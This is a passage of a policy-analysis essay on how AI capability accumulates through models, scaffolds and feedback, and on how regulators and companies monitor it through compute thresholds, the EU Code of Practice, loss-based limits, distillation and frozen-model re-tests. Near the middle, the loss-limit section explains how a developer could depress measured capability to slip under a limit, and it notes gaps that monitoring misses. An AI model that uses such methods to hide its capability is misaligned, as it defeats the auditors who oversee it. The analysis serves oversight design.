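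An explosion could also be more likely if some algorithms only become useful at large scale. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithms worth using, which smaller runs could never reveal. If an explosion began when training runs used 10³² operations, there might be many improvements available that don't exist at 10²⁷. Past progress with fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. But nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, so this is a reason for uncertainty about takeoff speed more than a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

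Better data may avoid part of the bottleneck. Epoch AI says AIs might cause an intelligence explosion just by building better training environments. But Ho and Whitfill say an explosion could be less likely if most progress turns out to have come from data. Both claims could be true, because relying on data that people must write or collect would slow the loop, while tasks that AIs can create and check would speed it up. Filtering existing text may help less, since a study that Forethought cites found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows.

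Epoch AI's essay leans against a software intelligence explosion, but estimates about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a single year. Many accelerations too small to meet that threshold would still be much faster than progress so far. The recent fall in pretraining loss shows that progress can speed up before AI research is fully automated.

### Fast accumulation and its limits

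Accumulation was slow for most of human history partly because each generation had to learn every skill again. But a computer can copy a program perfectly, and millions of agents can start using it within minutes, without anyone having to train a model first. In Henrich's model, this means there is no copying loss, so even a single agent could preserve an improvement that a small human population would gradually lose.

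In the simple growth model, this affects k more clearly than p. Suppose faster copying and testing make k ten times as large while p stays at 0.8. S then grows 32-fold in less than nine months instead of 7.2 years, and 1,024-fold in just over two years. The percentage growth rate still falls as S increases, but growth could transform AI before the slowdown matters. Defenders of the artifact view could therefore be wrong that progress will be gradual, even if they are right that it comes from accumulation.

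A change outside the model can also improve performance suddenly. For example, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Many agents could adopt such a change on the same day, and a developer who expected new abilities only from new models might not be ready for it. But OpenAI's products already used those settings, so this gain isn't an example of long-term accumulation.

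Fast copying doesn't help if agents can't tell which artifacts are good. They need to test new tools, and some tests take time. If each improvement depends on the result of the previous one and every test lasts a week, there can be at most 52 rounds a year, however many agents take part. If each round improves the system by 5%, the total gain after a year is about 12.6-fold. Daily tests would allow up to seven times as many rounds.

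Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even an unlimited number of researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Agents might design better experiments and run fewer bad ones, but some ideas would still have to come after others.

The limits are weakest where computers can check results quickly, as in software and formal mathematics. They are stronger in fields that depend on factories, patients or crops. More hardware would ease some of these limits, but Thorstad notes that building it requires materials, energy and new factories, which can't all be supplied thousands of times faster overnight. A takeoff could therefore be very fast in software and much slower in the rest of the economy.

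### Speed, warning signs and the spread of gains

The three views differ most in where they expect acceleration to begin.

| View | Likely speed | Early warning signs | Spread between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact view | Steady gains between model releases, fast where copying and testing are fast; growth slows if the model can't take on new tasks | Older models keep improving at new tasks as their tools and notes accumulate | Wide if developers share artifacts, narrow if they keep them private |
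| Model view | Jumps when new models appear, with training compute as the main limit | New models do much better even in a minimal scaffold | Narrow at first, because rivals need compute or access to a stronger model's outputs |
| Feedback view | Acceleration if returns stay above 1, otherwise a burst that fades | AI does more of the research, and improvements come faster without a matching rise in staff or compute | Narrowest if one company keeps its best models, tools and data for its own research |

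Even if AI capability grows through accumulated artifacts, the gains may not spread widely. Hanson expects isolated groups to fall behind because most useful ideas come from outside any one group. But a company can use everyone else's public code while keeping its own private. As its private tools and records become more useful, rivals can copy less of its capability from published work.

The model view does not guarantee a lasting lead either. If software becomes ten times more efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model about a year later, provided it gets equally good algorithms and data. Epoch AI uses fast software progress to explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Distillation may also have helped DeepSeek.

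Algorithms that work best at large scale make catching up harder, because a developer with less compute gains less from them even when they are published. In a software intelligence explosion, a delay of a few months could matter much more than it does now, because the leader might go through several rounds of improvement before a rival completed one. Ho and Whitfill warn that this could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries. Companies might also use their best AIs mainly for research, so progress could accelerate before most outsiders noticed.

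## What each view implies for monitoring AI capability

Governments and AI companies mostly look for dangerous capabilities when a developer trains or releases a new model. This works well if capability grows through better models. If it also grows through scaffolds, tools and shared files, a model could pass its tests and become more capable months later, with nothing to prompt a new check.

### Training-compute thresholds

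The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the text in force since July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

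Neither total changes when someone gives the model better tools. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold, and a new scaffold then improves its performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The agent now performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the legal count is still 5 × 10²⁴.

Better training methods and data cause a similar problem. At Ho's best guess of tenfold software progress a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take only 10²⁴ next year. Article 51 allows for this by requiring the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Under Recital 111 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), benchmarks should also supplement the compute threshold.

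The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold has systemic risk, and one criterion is which tools the model can use. The Commission can therefore take artifacts into account, but only after someone notices their effects. Compute is still useful for choosing which models to test, because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

### Tests before and after release

The EU's rules on testing are more detailed. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes one way for developers to comply with the Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply in other ways, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

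The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to whole AI systems, but it asks developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, any "other software into which the model may be integrated" and how much computation people may let it use on each task. An appendix requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for getting a model to show the most it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and run-time compute among the appendix's examples. The tests should match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it.

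Testers can use the best scaffolds available at release but not tools built afterward, so later tests matter a great deal under the artifact view. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that developers can define by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". Tests triggered by time could detect gradual accumulation, and tests triggered by a change in affordances (what the model can act on) could detect a powerful new tool. However, developers choose their own triggers, and the lighter tests don't have to meet the appendix's standards for elicitation.

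Developers must also repeat the full risk assessment when they have good reason to think that a model's risks have changed materially, for example because it has gained access to more tools. They must normally update their reports on their most capable models every six months. A separate yearly review covers the developer's safety framework and doesn't by itself require new tests of every model.

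The Code already includes much of the monitoring that the artifact view implies. Its main gap is artifacts made by outsiders, since a developer may never hear about a scaffold that someone else builds for its open-weight model. The six-month rule also excludes older models that are no longer among a developer's best, which are the most likely to improve without anyone monitoring them. Senate Bill 53 has a similar gap, because it requires a new public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when an outsider builds a scaffold for an existing one.

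### Company safety frameworks

AI companies also publish their own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies set capability thresholds, such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. The companies commit to protecting a model's weights more strongly and restricting its use when tests suggest that it is approaching a threshold.

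A capability threshold suits the artifact view better than a compute threshold because it applies however an agent gains the capability. But companies still have to repeat the tests. The sample framework in METR (2025) includes trigger points during both development and deployment, and safety margins so that a company acts before a model reaches the threshold. If the danger level on a test is 60% and the company expects later tools to add up to 15 points, it should act at 45%.

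The size of the margin is hard to choose. Changing the scaffold made almost no difference on some coding tests but added 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A margin large enough to cover the ARC-AGI-3 gain would trigger many needless restrictions in cases like the coding tests.

The threshold for automated AI research is especially hard for outsiders to test. Agents inside an AI company can use its private code, experiment records and research tools, which outside testers usually don't have. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. For AI research, that limit may depend on these private artifacts.

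### The dispute over a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new way to decide when AI companies should slow down. Pachocki suggested that they agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects models at the next levels of loss to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested.

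On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

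Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His comparison of four OpenAI models shows that loss can leave out a great deal.

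| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes the loss per token lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. That gap is larger than OpenAI's improvement from GPT-4 to the model that began producing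 groundbreaking mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the different tokens, and a shared test set would correct for the different code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could easily make such a test set.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln(0) is infinite, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would easily notice that, but a developer could be more subtle. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave each correct token only 80% of its usual probability, its loss would rise by −ln(0.8), or 0.22, to 0.98. It would then look about as weak as GPT-3.5, and the developer could reverse the change before using it.

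Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether hidden ability returns. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokens or to train for something other than predicting the next one. Outside checks would therefore be essential. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither of OpenAI's posts includes them. Kaplan, by contrast, suggests placing evaluators inside AI companies and tracking general capability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

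Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite these problems, as long as a reasonable outside party decides whether companies obey it. They expect people to notice the worst manipulation and improve the rules. They also argue that gains outside pretraining make the proposal incomplete but not harmful. This is a fair defence of the limit as a first step, though it depends on companies agreeing to the later steps.

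### The yardstick under each view

Under the artifact view, a limit on loss would miss capability gained from artifacts, because a frozen model's loss stays the same however many tools and notes accumulate around it. O’Shei (2026) similarly objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity can't show "what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a credential that lets software use an outside service). O’Shei would instead test whether agents complete tasks and stay within their permissions.

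Limits on research compute have the same weakness. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute companies use to improve AI, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable if progress comes from large training runs and experiments. But writing a skill file or changing a setting takes almost no compute, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such a change can improve performance. Finding these improvements by trial and error can take a lot of compute, so the limit might still slow some of them.

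The proposal to base a limit on loss makes most sense under the model view, because loss measures a change in the weights without any help from tools. Loss also has an advantage over training compute, because it falls when developers find more efficient methods. But reinforcement learning changes the weights too, so even a defender of the model view would need another limit for later training, which could reasonably be based on scores in a minimal scaffold.

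Under the feedback view, a limit on loss would weaken only one part of the loop. Companies could keep improving their scaffolds, datasets and training code. They could also keep training existing base models with reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think this alone might produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build more capable AIs without crossing the limit.

Unused improvements would also accumulate into what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If a company later broke the limit or regulators relaxed it, the company could apply them all at once and catch up quickly. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog, the fall in loss in 2026 shows what this might look like. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict the search for better training algorithms. They still think a temporary delay could be worthwhile if the benefit of the extra time outweighs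 the harm from faster progress afterwards.

Loss is most useful alongside other measures. It can show that base models are improving faster, but AI systems can keep becoming more capable even when loss is flat.

### What artifact monitoring would require

Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a model with the scaffold people will actually use when the aim is to measure typical performance, and taking the best of several scaffolds when the aim is to measure maximum capability. They note that a model could rank 20th with one scaffold and third with another.

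Reporting only the best result tends to overstate a model's success rate, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% in each of five scaffolds, and testers run each one on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the five will average about 56%. To avoid this bias, testers can choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

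Testing a model with several scaffolds quickly gets expensive when tasks are long. Running EdgeBench's 134 tasks for 12 hours each takes 1,608 agent-hours. Testing one model with five scaffolds, three runs each, would take about 24,000. Testers could save money by trying every scaffold on a small sample of tasks and running only the best two on the full set.

To measure what accumulates after release, testers also need to repeat the tests on the same model. Indexes that track new models can't replace these repeat tests. In simulations, Epoch AI's capability index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it would miss an old model that kept improving between releases. Companies would have to keep old models available, which takes computing capacity, and guarantee that the weights hadn't changed. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep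 a copy.

Tracking skill files and datasets is harder. A public registry could record a hash of each important file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone could then check whether an agent used a listed file. But changing a single character produces a different hash, and agents can rewrite a whole skill in seconds. Copies on private computers would also not appear in the registry.

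Inspecting agents' notes for a registry would also invade privacy, because they often contain customers' data and business secrets. Many useful skills and datasets come from volunteers and small companies, and requiring registration would discourage them from sharing while hardly affecting a large company that keeps its files private. Monitoring the effect of public files seems more practical. Testers could collect the most popular ones every few months and measure how much they help a frozen model on dangerous tasks. They would miss private artifacts, but they wouldn't need to know who had copies of each file.

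Securing scaffolds is a separate problem. The Code asks developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure, and company frameworks focus on weights. Gundlach and colleagues argue that scaffolds may need as much protection, and point out that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. A leaked scaffold could improve every model it works well with, but if it works well with only one, a thief also needs that model's weights. Companies can also make a stolen scaffold less useful by making it depend on services only they control.

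The risk from a leaked coding scaffold currently looks modest. Rivals can already use good public scaffolds, and in Liu and Han's tests Claude Code succeeded only slightly more often than the far simpler mini-SWE-agent. Private training environments, skill files and research records may be more valuable to steal because public substitutes are harder to find.

The evidence also gives a reason to limit artifact monitoring. In the test by Wang and colleagues, agents that revised their own scaffolds did no better on new tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored about the same in old and new versions of Claude Code. New models have brought much larger gains. Regular tests of a few frozen models are worthwhile because they could reveal a change in this pattern, but little evidence so far justifies tracking every file.

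### Distillation and the US advisory

Capability can also leave a company through its models' ordinary outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

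Reuters (2026) reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one of several factors.

Most current monitoring would miss this kind of transfer. Protecting the original model's weights doesn't prevent it, because nobody steals them. The new model may need much less training compute than the original, and testing the original doesn't reveal who is learning from it. All three views can explain this case, since the original model's answers start as an artifact and end up in the new model's weights.

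AI companies can detect some distillation by looking for accounts that send enormous numbers of similar requests. But a developer can spread its requests over many accounts, and better detection means recording and inspecting more of what ordinary customers do. Outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation contributes. The best experiment would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, but only its developer could do that. A wider gap between American and Chinese models after American companies block access would be weaker evidence, because limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could also widen it.

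### A quarterly re-test of a frozen model

Suppose a testing institute wants to know whether a model keeps getting more capable after its release. It stores a copy of the weights and writes 400 private tasks, some of which take many hours. Every three months it runs the model in two setups, one with the scaffold and files from release day and the other with the best scaffold, tools and public skill files available on the test date. Both setups have the same spending limit, and the agents work offline so they can't find solutions on the internet.

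| Invented success rates | Release | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 40% | 41% | 40% | 39% | 40% |
| Current setup | 48% | 51% | 53% | 56% | 58% |

The original setup is a control. Nothing in it has changed, so its score should stay flat. If the score rose, the institute should suspect an error, such as a leak of the answers into the agent's files.

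The institute also has to allow for chance. In Liu and Han's study, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks. If the same happened here, 52 of the 400 tasks would change between runs. The difference between two scores would then have a standard deviation of

√52 / 400 ≈ 1.8 percentage points,

and about 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 3.5 points. The 3-point rise in the first quarter could therefore be luck, but the 10-point rise over the year almost certainly isn't.

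This rise would show that artifacts made the frozen model more capable on these tasks. The institute could then remove the new scaffold, tools and skill files one at a time to see which mattered. Before concluding that artifacts were driving AI progress in general, it should also run a newer model of similar cost in the current setup.

| Frozen model over the year | Newer model in the current setup | Most likely explanation |
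|---|---|---|
| Rises | Scores about the same as the frozen model | Artifacts produced most of the recent gain on these tasks |
| Rises | Scores much higher | Artifacts and better models both contributed |
| Stays flat | Scores much higher | Progress came from better models, or from artifacts that only they can use |
| Stays flat | Scores about the same as the frozen model | Progress stalled, or the tasks can't detect it |

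The institute would also run the newer model in the original setup to separate the two explanations in the third row. If the newer model's advantage nearly disappeared there, that would mean the new artifacts matter but the old model can't use them. The feedback view predicts this kind of interaction. It also predicts that newer models will have written many of the files that help the old model, so a rise in the old model's performance wouldn't mean that it could have kept improving on its own.

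A flat line would be reassuring only about the artifacts the institute had tested. A company might have much better private tools, or the agent might have used public ones more effectively with a higher spending limit. The institute could ask the company to run the same tasks with its internal tools while an outside evaluator watched.

The results could also set the schedule for further tests. If the frozen model's score came within 10 points of a danger threshold, the amount it rises in a year here, the developer should repeat the full risk assessment immediately. If the score stayed flat for four quarters, the institute could reasonably test that model once a year and spend the money saved on testing a newer one.
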